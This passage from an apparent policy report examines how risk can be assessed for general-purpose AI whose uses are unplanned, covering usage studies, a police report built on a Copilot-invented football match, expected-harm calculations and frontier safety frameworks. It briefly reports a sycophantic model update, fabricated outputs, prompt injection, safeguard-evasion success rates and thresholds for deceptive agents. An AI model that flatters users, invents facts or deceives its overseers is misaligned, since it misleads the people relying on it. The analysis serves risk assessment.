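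Open-ended input is also a matter of degree. Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025), in *What's Really Different with AI?*, argue that much of the difficulty people attribute to AI in self-driving cars comes from the street. In their example, a pedestrian is about to step out from between two parked cars. If the engineers have left hidden areas out of their description of the road, a hand-written program will be as unprepared as a trained model. Either way, the engineers must correct the description, and with a trained model they must also add labelled examples of hidden areas to the training data. Nolte and colleagues do count some problems as specific to AI: training data may not cover the situations a model will meet, engineers cannot follow the model's inner workings, and a slight change in input may considerably alter its output.

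Ordinary software can also react abruptly to a slight change. On Ariane 5, moving a value from just under the 16-bit limit to just over it was enough to destroy the rocket. But an engineer could work out that limit by reading the conversion instruction in the code. A language model also has limits. It may, for example, give a wrong dose when a drug's concentration is written in an unusual way. Nobody chose these limits and no instruction in the model sets them, so a hospital using the model can look for them only by testing.

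The methods for reused parts therefore lack information they need. The FDA asks about design limitations on the assumption that someone can derive them from the design. A developer can publish a useful list of known weaknesses, but it includes only those that testers happened to find. Checking a new use against the old assumptions is harder still. The Ariane engineers had reasoned that the speed variable would stay small, and a more careful review could have recovered that reasoning and tested it against the new trajectory. But if a pedestrian detector relies on the pavement in its training pictures, a review of the engineers' reasoning won't reveal this, because no engineer ever assumed that pavement would be present.

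For the same reason, a language model's developer has to test the model to find out what it can do. A spreadsheet's developer knows what each function does, though not what people will calculate with it.

Large ordinary programs are arguably also beyond anyone's full understanding. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) treats general-purpose AI as the extreme case of an old problem, the "curse of flexibility". The strength of materials limits what a bridge designer can attempt, but the main limit on software is what people can understand, which designers easily exceed. The Ariane board made a similar complaint in 1996, that flexible software encourages demanding requirements and complex programs that are difficult to assess. Dobbe concludes that simpler models may be better for many safety-critical purposes.

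The missing specification is partly a difference of degree, as Dobbe's argument implies, since many programs have poor specifications and some have none. But ordinary software and language models seem to differ in kind, at least for now, in how well people can trace their failures. When ordinary software fails, people can usually trace the failure to particular instructions that somebody wrote. GAO's auditors checked the army's account of the Patriot by examining its programs and selected machine instructions. Researchers can explain parts of what happens inside a language model, but they cannot yet tell from its parameters which dosing questions it will get wrong.

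This difference comes from training, so it also applies to narrow AI, but the makers of a pedestrian detector can choose training pictures that resemble the streets where it will be used. The developers of an operating system cannot foresee its uses, but they can document each function so that a device maker can check the ones it needs. The developer of a general-purpose model can do neither, because the uses are too many and varied to sample and the model has no separate functions to document.

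## What are general-purpose AI systems used for that their makers did not plan?

The developer of a general-purpose model can't list the model's uses before release but can count many of them afterwards, at least when people use the model through the developer's own website or app. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, both publish such counts. Most of the uses are unsurprising.

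### What people ask for

Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, most of them OpenAI researchers, carried out the best-known study, *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025). They randomly sampled 1.58 million messages from over 1.1 million conversations, according to the summary in *What ChatGPT Users Want*. Practical guidance (28.3%), writing (28.1%) and seeking information (21.3%) made up more than three quarters of the messages. The researchers also sorted messages by what the user wanted. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* reports that 49% asked for information or advice, 40% asked the model to carry out a task, and 11% expressed something without seeking either.

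OpenAI now updates these figures regularly. Its *From asking to doing* (2026) covers use up to the middle of that year, and the same three categories still lead. The fastest-growing category is multimedia, such as making and analysing pictures, at 7.8% of messages. People are more than twice as likely to give ChatGPT a task at work as outside it.

In the June edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) counts conversations instead of messages and sorts them by what Claude produced. The most common products were explanations (17%), documents and reports (15%) and guidance (11%). Code and other technical work together made up about a sixth. Use also varied with the time of day and week. Requests for sleep advice peaked at about five in the morning. About 35% of conversations were personal on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends, when people asked less for business letters and slides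 and more for emotional support, medical information and investment advice.

OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) describes people using ChatGPT for a broader range of tasks over time, so even a developer that drew up an accurate list of uses at release would have to keep adding to it.

### Counting without reading

To produce these figures, software removes identifying details from the messages, and a language model then assigns each message to a category. Nobody at OpenAI reads them. Chatterji and colleagues checked how reliable the model's choices were by comparing them with human judgements on a public collection of chatbot conversations. For the continuing series, OpenAI (2026) publishes a figure only if it covers enough people, and adds a little random noise so that nobody can identify an individual from the statistics. Anthropic uses a similar method, described in the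 January edition of its index (Anthropic, 2026). It asks Claude set questions about anonymised transcripts, such as whether the conversation was for work and how successful Claude was.

Claude can judge success only from the transcript, so if a nurse asked for a pump rate, received a wrong one and thanked Claude, the conversation would probably count as a success.

The counts also leave out a good deal of use. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) covers only accounts that individuals manage, and excludes business accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI accepts that it therefore probably understates business and technical use. The data also excludes users who gave an age under 18 and those who refused to let OpenAI train on their conversations. These exclusions are sensible, but the second may remove the people with the most private things to discuss.

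Many people use a model through another company's product, which sends requests to the model over a programming interface. Anthropic counts such requests when it receives them directly. If a hospital built a dosing assistant this way, Anthropic could classify the requests but might not know who was asking or what the hospital had told its staff. The developer of a model that anyone can download, such as Olmo 3, may have no record of how it is used, because the model can run entirely on the user's own computer.

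For safety assessment, the most serious gap in these studies is that they count topics and tasks but do not record what people do with the answers. Hazard analysis depends on that context. A classifier could label the nurse's question as health or arithmetic, but the label would not show whether the nurse then set the pump to that rate, checked it with a pharmacist, or was only revising for an exam.

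### Unforeseen, discouraged or underestimated

A use can depart from a developer's plans in three ways: nobody foresaw it, the developer foresaw and discouraged it, or the developer expected it to stay small.

Well-documented cases of uses that nobody foresaw are rare. This may be partly because a classifier with a fixed list of categories will put a strange new use under "other". The best example is probably programming. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen et al., 2021) reports that OpenAI's GPT-3 could write simple programs from a description in English, although it had not been explicitly trained to do so. OpenAI then trained a model on code for this purpose and began offering it to outside programmers a little over a year after GPT-3's release. Programming is now one of the main uses developers design their models for.

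Anthropic built Claude Code for programmers, but some people use it to write blog posts. In the median session of this kind, the user gives one instruction, while people who write a post in Anthropic's chat and office products typically go through 13 rounds with Claude. This use is fairly harmless, but it shows that people can carry a way of working from one task to another, in this case one with less human checking along the way.

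OpenAI foresaw that people would use its models for health questions and discouraged it. Its usage policies of March 2023 told customers never to use the models to diagnose or treat serious conditions. By the end of 2025, about a quarter of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users still asked a health question each week, and more than 40 million people did so every day, according to EMARKETER's *1 in 4 regular ChatGPT users submit prompts about healthcare weekly*. EMARKETER also repeats OpenAI's figures that over 5% of all messages concern health and that this amounts to billions of messages a week. These two figures are hard to reconcile, because 5% of the 2.5 billion messages a day that United Nations University gives for 2025 would be about 875 million a week. The number of people is more useful here, and it has probably grown, since ChatGPT now has more than a billion users.

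OpenAI's attitude to medical use of ChatGPT changed as that use grew. According to EMARKETER, the company has presented ChatGPT as a remedy for shortages of clinicians, for example by helping to interpret a CT scan. In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a separate part of the app that can draw on a user's medical records, but still said it was not for diagnosis or treatment. A patient who asks what a scan shows, and whether to worry, would find it hard to tell whether that counts as asking for a diagnosis.

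People have good reasons to use ChatGPT for health questions. Fierce Healthcare's *40M people use ChatGPT to get answers to healthcare questions, OpenAI says* reports that ChatGPT received more than 580,000 health messages a week from parts of the United States over half an hour's drive from a general hospital. Another 1.6 to 1.9 million a week dealt with health insurance, including comparing plans and disputing bills. For many of these people, the realistic alternative was a web search or no help at all, and a mistake about an insurance plan rarely injures anyone. But OpenAI's figures don't measure outcomes, and a trial of chatbots for medical advice gives some reason to doubt that people always make better decisions after using them.

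Emotional support is the clearest case of a use that developers foresaw but underestimated. In the 1960s, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist, and was disturbed to find people confiding in it. In 2024, OpenAI listed emotional reliance among the possible risks of its model GPT-4o. In April 2025, it released an update that made the model flatter users and agree with them too readily, then withdrew the update within days. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI admitted that people were seeking deeply personal advice from ChatGPT much more than they had a year earlier, and that the company had not made this use a main focus.

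Emotional support and companionship are still a small share of all use. Chatterji and colleagues put relationships and personal reflection at 1.9% of ChatGPT messages. Anthropic's *How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship* (2025) found that 2.9% of Claude conversations were emotional, and that companionship and role play together made up less than 0.5%. These results surprised many people, because Zao-Sanders had ranked therapy and companionship as the leading use of generative AI in *Harvard Business Review* earlier that year. But Zao-Sanders relied on online forum posts, and people are more likely to post about a chatbot that helped them through a divorce than about one that shortened an email. The developers' records are a better guide to how common this use is, even though OpenAI's leave out teenagers.

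Even 1.9% of ChatGPT's 2.5 billion daily messages is about 48 million. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is 1.2 million people a week. A medical device maker would not ignore a group of patients that large, even if most of its customers were healthy.

The effects of these conversations on people are less clear. Anthropic found that users tended to sound slightly more positive at the end of such a conversation than at the start, but it had no data on how they felt the next day. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang et al., 2025) reports a four-week experiment with 981 people, in which those who used the chatbot most were lonelier and more dependent on it by the end. But participants chose how long to spend with it, so loneliness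 may have led to heavy use rather than the reverse.

### A match that never took place

A use that looks ordinary can also cause trouble because of where someone puts the system's answer. In autumn 2025, West Midlands Police, the force for Birmingham, was preparing for a football match on 6 November between Aston Villa and the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv. The city council's Safety Advisory Group, which advises on safety at sports grounds, had to consider whether Maccabi's supporters could attend. The group relied heavily on police evidence, much of which concerned disorder around Maccabi's match in Amsterdam a year earlier.

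The police briefed the group on 7 October. The group's chair then asked for clearer reasons for keeping the supporters out, and a senior officer replied by letter on 10 October. On 16 October the group advised a ban. After strong public criticism, including from the prime minister, the police wrote a longer report for a meeting on 24 October, where the group was to reconsider the question.

Cooke (2026), in *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*, examined this evidence as chief inspector of constabulary. Cooke listed eight inaccuracies in the report of 24 October, including these:

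| What the police reported | What Cooke found |
|---|---|
| Maccabi's latest match in Britain was against West Ham United on 9 November 2023 | No such match took place |
| 5,000 officers policed the disorder in Amsterdam | Dutch commanders said 1,200 |
| Maccabi fans threw members of the public into the river | One Maccabi supporter ended up in a canal, apparently thrown in by a pro-Palestinian group |
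| Maccabi fans seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers | Official Dutch reports mention one assault on one driver |
| Several Dutch officers suffered injuries | One officer lost some hearing |

The West Ham match came from Copilot, Microsoft's general-purpose assistant. A member of the force told Cooke's inspectors this and called the match an "AI hallucination", the usual term for a false statement that a model presents as fact. *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), a report by members of parliament on the Home Affairs Committee, also attributes some of the force's key claims about Amsterdam to a Copilot query, and traces some of the questionable information in the letter of 10 October to an AI search, based on confidential evidence. It does not specify which claims.

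The order of events makes it hard to say how much the tool influenced the ban. According to Hansard (2026), Karen Bradley, who chairs the Committee, told the House of Commons that the police had cited the fictitious match as one reason for the ban. But the match appeared only in the report of 24 October, eight days after the group first advised the ban, so it cannot have influenced that first decision, although the AI-derived material in the earlier letter could have.

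Copilot was also far from the only source of error. The chief constable told the Committee that the figure of 5,000 officers was a "professional assumption". Cooke concluded that confirmation bias had led the force to overstate the part Maccabi's supporters played in disorder that was real and serious. Given that bias, the force might well have presented an unbalanced case even without AI.

The force has a dedicated intelligence structure that could have caught such errors, but Cooke found that some of the material in the report had not passed through it, and that the officer responsible for intelligence had not helped prepare the report. Bradley pointed to an even simpler check, telephoning the police in London to ask how the West Ham match had gone.

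The force was then slow to find out what its staff had done. Craig Guildford, the chief constable, told the Committee on 1 December that the reference to the match came from "social media scraping". On 6 January he said that it came from a Google search and that the force did not use AI. Six days later he wrote to correct this and apologise. The Committee accepted that he had not misled it intentionally, since staff had not told him about Copilot, but noted that others in the force knew by the second hearing.

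Guildford has since retired. In August 2026 the IOPC (2026), the independent body that investigates police conduct in England and Wales, announced that it was investigating Guildford, along with a senior officer and a staff member, for possible gross misconduct, and two other officers for possible misconduct. The staff member allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of the briefings. The IOPC has not yet decided whether anyone has a case to answer.

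The inspectorate published its final report in September. According to Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026), the inspectors want chief constables to have quality checks for any intelligence product made with AI. They also want new guidance under which members of safety advisory groups declare their use of AI and always have a person verify the results.

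If Microsoft classified its users' requests as OpenAI does, a search for a football club's past matches would count as seeking information, one of the most common uses. Microsoft certainly foresaw that people would use Copilot to look things up, but it could not have planned for the answer to go into a police report and influence who could attend a public event. The finding that most use is ordinary is therefore less reassuring than it seems, because this case would count as ordinary in the usage studies.

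### Use at work without approval

Bradley told the Commons that the force had been considering using AI but had not authorised it at the time. An ethics panel had questioned the force about AI only weeks before the report, according to The Jewish Chronicle.

Surveys suggest that unapproved use is common. Microsoft and LinkedIn's *Work Trend Index* (2024), a survey of 31,000 people in 31 countries, found that 78% of those who used AI at work brought their own tools. Bringing a tool is not always against the rules, however, and Microsoft had an interest in the result because it sells employers an approved alternative. *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), a survey of over 48,000 people in 47 countries conducted with the accounting firm KPMG, found that almost half of the employees who used AI admitted to using it in ways that broke their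 employer's policies, for example by putting company information into a public chatbot. Two thirds had relied on an answer without checking it, and more than half had made mistakes at work because of AI.

People may understate such behaviour even in an anonymous survey, and "mistakes" can cover anything from a clumsy sentence to a false police report. Both surveys are also old for this field. Still, they make the events in Birmingham seem less unusual.

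Blease and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,006 family doctors in the United Kingdom for *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Primary Care*. One in five used tools such as ChatGPT in their clinical work, although they had little guidance on doing so. Of those who did, 28% had used the tools to suggest possible diagnoses, almost as many as had used them to write up notes after an appointment.

An employer can ban the tools. West Midlands Police stopped using Copilot after the affair, The Jewish Chronicle reported. But a chatbot ban is difficult to enforce when staff can use one on their phones, and it gives them a reason to hide their use. Undisclosed use had already led a chief constable to give parliament a wrong answer. A hospital that approves a particular assistant at least knows about the use and can examine its hazards. In the survey by Gillespie and colleagues, only about 40% of employees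 said their workplace had any policy or guidance on generative AI.

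## How can risk be assessed when the uses are unknown?

Copilot described a football match that never took place, and the mistake mattered because a police force put it into a report. The same mistake would have been harmless in a pub quiz. Risk assessors therefore have to consider how people use a model's answers as well as how often those answers are wrong.

For a model with many uses, an assessor can combine probability and severity by adding up the expected harm over all of them:

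expected harm = Σ P(c) × [Σ P(h | c) × S(h, c)], with the outer sum over contexts c and the inner sum over harms h.

P(c) is the share of the model's outputs used in context c. P(h | c) is the probability that an output used in c leads to harm h, and S(h, c) is the severity of h in c. The result is the average harm per output.

### One error rate, three totals

In a hypothetical example, people use a model for e-mail drafts, hospital discharge summaries and police logs, and 2% of its outputs contain a false statement, whatever the use. Severity is measured in points, with one point equal to the trouble of sending a corrected e-mail.

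| Use | Harm | Share of errors that lead to it | Severity (points) | Expected harm per 1,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E-mail draft | A correction | 10% | 1 | 2 |
| Discharge summary | A needless appointment | 20% | 10 | 40 |
| Discharge summary | A wrong drug dose | 1% | 1,000 | 200 |
| Police log | A wasted inquiry | 20% | 10 | 40 |
| Police log | A wrongful arrest | 0.5% | 1,000 | 100 |

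A thousand discharge summaries contain 20 errors. On average these cause 4 needless appointments and 0.2 wrong doses, or 240 points in all. A thousand police logs come to 140 points and a thousand e-mail drafts to 2. The total for the model depends on the mix:

| E-mail drafts | Discharge summaries | Police logs | Expected harm per 1,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 1% | 1% | 5.8 |
| 80% | 15% | 5% | 44.6 |
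| 40% | 30% | 30% | 114.8 |

Expected harm rises about twentyfold from the top row to the bottom, although the model and its error rate stay the same. The developer would have to cut the error rate from 2% to 0.1% to offset the increase. Even in the top row, the e-mail drafts account for only about a third of the harm.

The average harm per output can also be misleading. If people asked the model for another million e-mail drafts, the average would fall, but patients would be no safer. An assessor should therefore also look at the total harm from each serious use.

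Real models are more complicated than this. Khlaaf points out that hardware parts fail at random, at rates engineers can measure, while software fails systematically, whenever particular conditions arise. An error rate such as 2% is an average over a particular set of test questions. If the model misreads one way of writing a dose, a hospital that writes doses that way will see an error rate far above that average.

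Errors in different places may also share a cause. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) asks developers to consider correlated failures across high-stakes uses. If a hundred hospitals rely on one model with a flaw that causes dosing errors, the expected harm is the same as if each hospital's system had its own unrelated flaw of the same size, but the wrong doses may all come in the same week.

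Finally, a model can do harm without making any error. For example, a user may ask for a phishing e-mail, which tricks its reader into opening a dangerous link, and the model may write a good one. Khlaaf argues that AI developers shouldn't treat a system as safe just because it does what they intended, since safety engineers also look for harm from intended behaviour.

### Who can estimate which term

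Barrett and colleagues recommend that each organisation take on the parts of risk assessment for which it has the information or the ability. For the formula, the parts divide roughly like this:

| Quantity | Developer | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Share of outputs in each context | Can count uses of its own app after release, but knows little about use through other products | Knows its own approved uses |
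| Error rate on a kind of task | Can test many tasks, with guesses about the inputs | Can test on its own documents |
| Chance that an error leads to harm | Mostly has to guess | Knows who checks the output and what they do with it |
| Severity | Can estimate it for extreme harms, such as a pandemic | Knows which people a mistake would affect |
| Failures common to many deployers | Can compare reports from all of them | Knows only its own |

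The developer knows the most about the model, but the deployer knows the most about the consequences of using it, and that knowledge is harder to get any other way. A hospital can measure an error rate on its own records without the developer's help, but the developer can't find out whether the doctors on a particular ward read the summaries they sign.

Safety targets in older industries avoid this problem because their units include a context. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) cites the American rule that failures which would prevent an aircraft from flying and landing safely should have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight-hour. People know roughly what happens in an hour of flight. A chatbot's answer has no such standard content, so one harmful answer in a million could be a very good result or a very bad one.

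### Choosing the use first

Khlaaf considers it intractable to assess the risk of a general-purpose model without an operational envelope, a defined set of conditions for its use, because the model has too many applications, each with its own risks. Nobody has a standard way to approve "generic" vehicles for every domain either. Khlaaf thinks it would be unproductive to insist on solving the problem for all uses first.

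Khlaaf's solution is to write an operational design domain for each intended use and assess each one separately. The description has five categories:

- **Application or domain.** Khlaaf lists 17 examples, including health, law and journalism. For the discharge summaries, an assessor would record health, and might narrow it to adults leaving a surgical ward.
- **Users and agents.** These include people who never touch the system, such as the patients in the summaries and those whose records went into the training data. If a person is supposed to check the output, the assessor also records that person's role. Khlaaf lists nine such roles, from correcting errors to being a "warm body", who is there mainly so that a human is involved.
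- **Vector.** This is the part of the system through which harm could arise, such as a sensor, the training data, the model, the interface or the arrangements for monitoring and updates.
- **Protected characteristics.** Age, disability, language and race are among them. Khlaaf gives them their own category because most of the harms that researchers have identified fall disproportionately on protected groups.
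- **Assets.** These are things the organisation could lose, such as data, money, equipment and staff.

The assessor works through combinations of these categories and asks what hazard could arise from each. Khlaaf's template includes the example of a skin-cancer classifier whose training images did not properly represent some groups of patients. The domain is health, the vector is training data, and the protected characteristic is race. The classifier could mistake a cancer for something harmless. The assessor rates each hazard on a grid of four severity levels and five frequency levels, chooses measures to reduce it, and rates it again, repeating the process until no unacceptable risk remains.

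Going through the categories prompts an assessor to consider terms in the formula that a test of the model would miss. In the example above, 1% of errors in discharge summaries led to a wrong dose. That figure might be 0.1% if a doctor compared every summary with the patient's notes, or 10% if the doctor signed forty summaries an hour with little checking.

But the method does not supply the figures. Khlaaf explicitly leaves estimating likelihood out of scope, because a model's design determines how it learns, not what it learns. Severity ratings are also open to dispute. Khlaaf's template rates the missed skin cancers as "critical", the second level, which covers discrimination that may lead to physical harm. However, a missed cancer can kill, and death belongs to the top level.

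Later work has tried to make risks easier to identify for people who are not safety engineers. Piorkowski, Richards and colleagues (2025), in *Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses*, treat a model's use as the main factor in deciding which risks matter. A model that occasionally summarises documents wrongly may pose little risk when someone uses it to summarise a film review, but a high risk when a lawyer uses it to summarise a contract.

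The IBM team took five risks from the company's catalogue and asked five AI risk researchers, including one of the paper's authors, when each risk might apply. The researchers gave 14 conditions, which the team turned into three questionnaires. A product owner or an expert in the field answers the questionnaire about the use before anyone has chosen a model. Data scientists answer the other two, one when the organisation acquires a model and one when they adapt it to the use.

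The paper illustrates this with a chatbot for a tourist attraction's visitor centre. Visitors, some of whom may be malicious, will type their own questions and see the answers, so the questionnaire flags prompt injection. It may also flag offensive output if the developer's documentation does not state whether anyone screened the training text for it. Piorkowski and colleagues prefer to treat missing information as a possible risk, but leave the choice to the organisation.

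Dividing the assessment into questionnaires also makes it more practical to assess each use separately, because a company that uses the same model for a second purpose does not need to answer the questions about the model again. Still, the questionnaires produce only a list of potential risks for other people to examine, and the team developed them for only a few risks and an imaginary chatbot.

Assessing risk for a fixed use works well when an organisation has chosen the use, but fails when none has. A nurse who asks a chatbot for a pump rate won't fill in a questionnaire first, and a member of West Midlands Police used Copilot without telling the chief constable. A developer could publish a list of the uses it has assessed and discourage others, but people kept asking ChatGPT about their health even though OpenAI discouraged it.

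Deliberate misuse is a further difficulty because the developer has to imagine what criminals might do. According to Ziosi and colleagues, most organisations do not list possible misuses systematically. Published catalogues can help. In *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024) offer theirs as a checklist but warn that it is incomplete.

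### Testing for dangerous abilities

Developers assess models for a few extremely severe harms without waiting to learn how the models will be used. Even a tiny probability of an attack that killed a million people would outweigh a great many less severe harms, such as errors in discharge summaries. A developer with hundreds of millions of users can also assume that a few of them have terrible intentions. The developer doesn't yet know whether the model would help those users enough to matter, but can test for that before release.

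Leading developers therefore publish frontier safety frameworks, which define which abilities call for stronger protection. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has one threshold for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use known kinds of chemical or biological weapons. A higher threshold covers new weapons with consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19. A model reaches this threshold if a well-funded team working on such weapons could use it in place of a leading specialist, of whom there are a few hundred.

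OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control over a model. It counts a harm as severe if, for instance, the model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in one incident. OpenAI sets out three tiers of ability for most of these categories. At the top tier for cyberattacks, a model with suitable tools can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help.

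A developer can act on such a threshold before a model has any users, and without knowing how it will be used. In August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out this level of ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company paused internal work with Astra that did not meet its stricter security rules and began monitoring everything the model did as an agent.

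The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which developers can follow to show that they comply with EU law, takes a somewhat broader approach. Ziosi and colleagues report that developers following the code should model how a risk could lead to harm and estimate the risk as a score, a grid of probability and impact, or a probability distribution. They should also leave a safety margin, partly because a model may become more capable after the assessment or testers may not have found everything it can do. The code lists context as a possible source of risk, but Ziosi and colleagues find that companies' own frameworks concentrate on abilities and cover context less systematically.

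A model's abilities are only a proxy for risk, because they show which harms are possible but not how probable they are. The probability also depends on who wants to do the harm, what else they need and what defences they face. McDermid and colleagues make a similar point about tests in which people try to get round a model's safeguards. These attempts often succeed tens of per cent of the time. Whether that rate is acceptable depends on the use, although it would alarm an engineer used to targets of one failure in a million.

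When a model's uses are unknown, developers often estimate how much it adds to an existing risk, which they call marginal risk. The result depends on what the model is compared with. OpenAI's middle tier for biological and chemical weapons compares it with the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic's higher threshold compares it with a world that has only the best models of 2023. Other comparisons use the developer's previous model or a competitor's. Ziosi and colleagues warn that total risk can then grow unnoticed. If each of seven successive models raised the probability of an attack by 10%, a developer might accept every one of them, yet the probability would have almost doubled.

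These frameworks don't cover more ordinary harms. A model could stay below every threshold and still give a nurse the wrong pump rate or a police officer a false match. Some severe harms are also hard to assess from a model's abilities alone. OpenAI is still working out how to estimate severity and probability for manipulation, as it does for its other three categories. It thinks that monitoring after release often works better for manipulation than testing beforehand.

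One threshold in Anthropic's policy depends partly on how a system is used. It applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets, if they also have some capacity for independent action and deception. Two copies of the same model could fall on different sides of it if one ran experiments inside an AI company and the other drafted e-mails in an estate agent's office.

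### Is safety a property of the model?

Researchers have debated how much anyone can learn about risk from the model alone. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that, with a few exceptions, safety questions are meaningless without a specified context. Their essay is mainly about misuse.

Narayanan and Kapoor's clearest example is phishing. A phishing e-mail may just remind someone of a deadline and ask them to open an attachment. The danger is in the attachment, which the model never receives. They would put the defences where the attack arrives, in e-mail scanners and lists of dangerous websites, because a developer could prevent phishing only by making the model refuse to write e-mails. Similarly, a propagandist can ask for accurate summaries of real news stories and add misleading context afterwards. They cite research in which true but misleading posts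 increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false ones.

They accept that some material, such as sexual images of children, is harmful however it is used. They originally listed non-consensual intimate images as another exception, but withdrew it after a reader pointed out that a model cannot detect whether the person pictured has consented. They added, however, that a developer may reasonably make a model refuse all nudity, because users lose much less than they would if it refused all e-mails.

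That correction weakens their general claim. If a model cannot distinguish good requests from bad ones, its developer can still build in a safety measure by making it refuse both. Whether this is sensible depends on how much good the refused requests would have done, which varies from one subject to another.

O'Keefe (2024), in *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, similarly replies that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or the place of use, and that blanket statements excluding either kind are unhelpful.

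Biological weapons are the hardest case for both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that information about pathogens is already on the internet, and that the difficult parts are getting materials, growing cells and spreading the result. They add that most of the questions a terrorist would ask concern biology in general. The importance of this can be seen by treating an attack as a series of steps that must all succeed. Suppose, hypothetically, that there are four, three with a 90% chance of success and one with a 1% chance:

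0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.7%.

If a model made the three easy steps certain to succeed, the overall chance of success would rise only to 1%. If it instead raised the chance of completing the difficult step from 1% to 10%, the overall chance would rise to 7.3%. A test of whether a model knows facts about pathogens may therefore measure help with a step that was already easy. Ziosi and colleagues describe recent attempts to model attacks step by step, including nine models of cyberattacks.

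Anthropic's thresholds largely meet this objection because they cover the whole process. The lower one covers obtaining and deploying a weapon as well as making it, and the higher one covers everything from design to dissemination. A model that could help with all of this would increase the danger in many contexts, whether the user was a lone extremist, a sect or a state. The developer could conclude that the risk had risen without knowing what share of users each group made up, but it would need to know much more to estimate the size of the increase.

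This reasoning is weaker for abilities that also help defenders. A model that finds an unknown flaw in a hospital's software could help an attacker break in or help the supplier repair it, so a better model could raise or lower the total harm, depending on who uses it first. The evidence also goes out of date quickly. In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor reported that openly available models added little risk through automated searches for software flaws, but two years later OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the highest level of cyber ability the company defines. Narayanan and Kapoor had also recommended testing models for early warning of such abilities, so the two positions are closer in practice than their titles suggest.

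Narayanan and Kapoor also leave out harms to people who trust a flawed model's legal or medical advice, and say studying models makes sense for those harms. Their argument against relying on the model therefore applies more to phishing and propaganda than to the nurse. An error rate on dosing questions would be useful to her hospital, but it would not show whether anyone checks the pump.

### Passing the developer's findings on

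McDermid and colleagues try to connect upstream work on the model with downstream work in the context of use. They want the developer's tests to produce information that a deployer can use in its own hazard analysis.

One approach starts from HAZOP (hazard and operability study), an established method originally used for flows in chemical plants. Engineers apply a list of guidewords to each flow, such as "omission", "commission", "too much" and "other than". For a discharge summary, they might consider whether the model could leave out an allergy, add an illness the patient does not have, write so much that the family doctor stops reading, or name a different drug.

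McDermid and colleagues propose that developers identify comparable "deviation classes" for general-purpose models, meaning general ways in which the models go wrong. Each deployer would then work out what those failures could lead to in its own setting. For instance, a developer might find that its model tends to overlook items in the middle of long documents. A hospital would then know to check for missing allergies in patients with long records, and a police force would know to check long witness statements, even if the developer knew about neither use.

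McDermid and colleagues treat the dangerous abilities in the frontier frameworks separately, as what aircraft engineers call "particular risks". The standard example is an engine that bursts and throws out fragments, which can cut power, hydraulic and fuel lines at once. Such an event doesn't fit an analysis of one component at a time. Similarly, the theft of a model's parameters would affect many sectors, as would a fault that stopped the booking systems for trains, ships and aircraft on the same day. They suggest that national AI regulators examine these risks, while each sector's existing regulator deals with specific uses.

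They also warn about common-mode failures, in which two parts fail in the same way at the same time. Suppose the hospital checks the summaries with a second model that catches nine errors in ten. If it were equally likely to catch every kind of error, the share of summaries with a false statement would fall from 2% to 0.2%. But two models trained on much the same text may miss the same kinds of error. The second might then catch nine in ten of the errors in a general test but almost none of those the first model makes. Only the developers know enough about the training to judge how likely this is, but they don't know that the hospital has combined the two models.

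This approach divides responsibilities more clearly than the others, but nobody has yet shown that it works. McDermid and colleagues call the deviation classes speculative. A deviation is a departure from intended behaviour, which is easy to define for a pump that should deliver 0.9 millilitres an hour but much harder for a model that can write either a poem or a diagnosis. They also doubt that engineers can do the analysis by hand as fast as models change, and suggest using AI to search for deviations.

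It also needs someone downstream to receive the information. McDermid and colleagues distinguish applications built on a general-purpose model from the public's direct use of the model, and think upstream findings need to feed into downstream analysis only for applications. The nurse with the chatbot is a direct user, as were the police.

When people use a chatbot directly, the company that runs it is the closest thing to a deployer, because it designs the interface and keeps the conversations. OpenAI could assess health advice as a use in Khlaaf's sense by identifying the typical users, the hazards and their severity. It could not tell from its records how often a wrong answer leads to harm, but it could ask a sample of users what they did after getting the advice. This task falls to OpenAI under the principle that Barrett and colleagues propose, because only OpenAI has the records needed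 to draw the sample.

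## How well do tests before release predict performance in a particular use?

A hospital choosing a language model for its dosing assistant can look up many test scores, such as the share of medical exam questions each model answers correctly. It then has to work out what those scores imply about how well the model will perform with the hospital's nurses, pumps and newborn patients.

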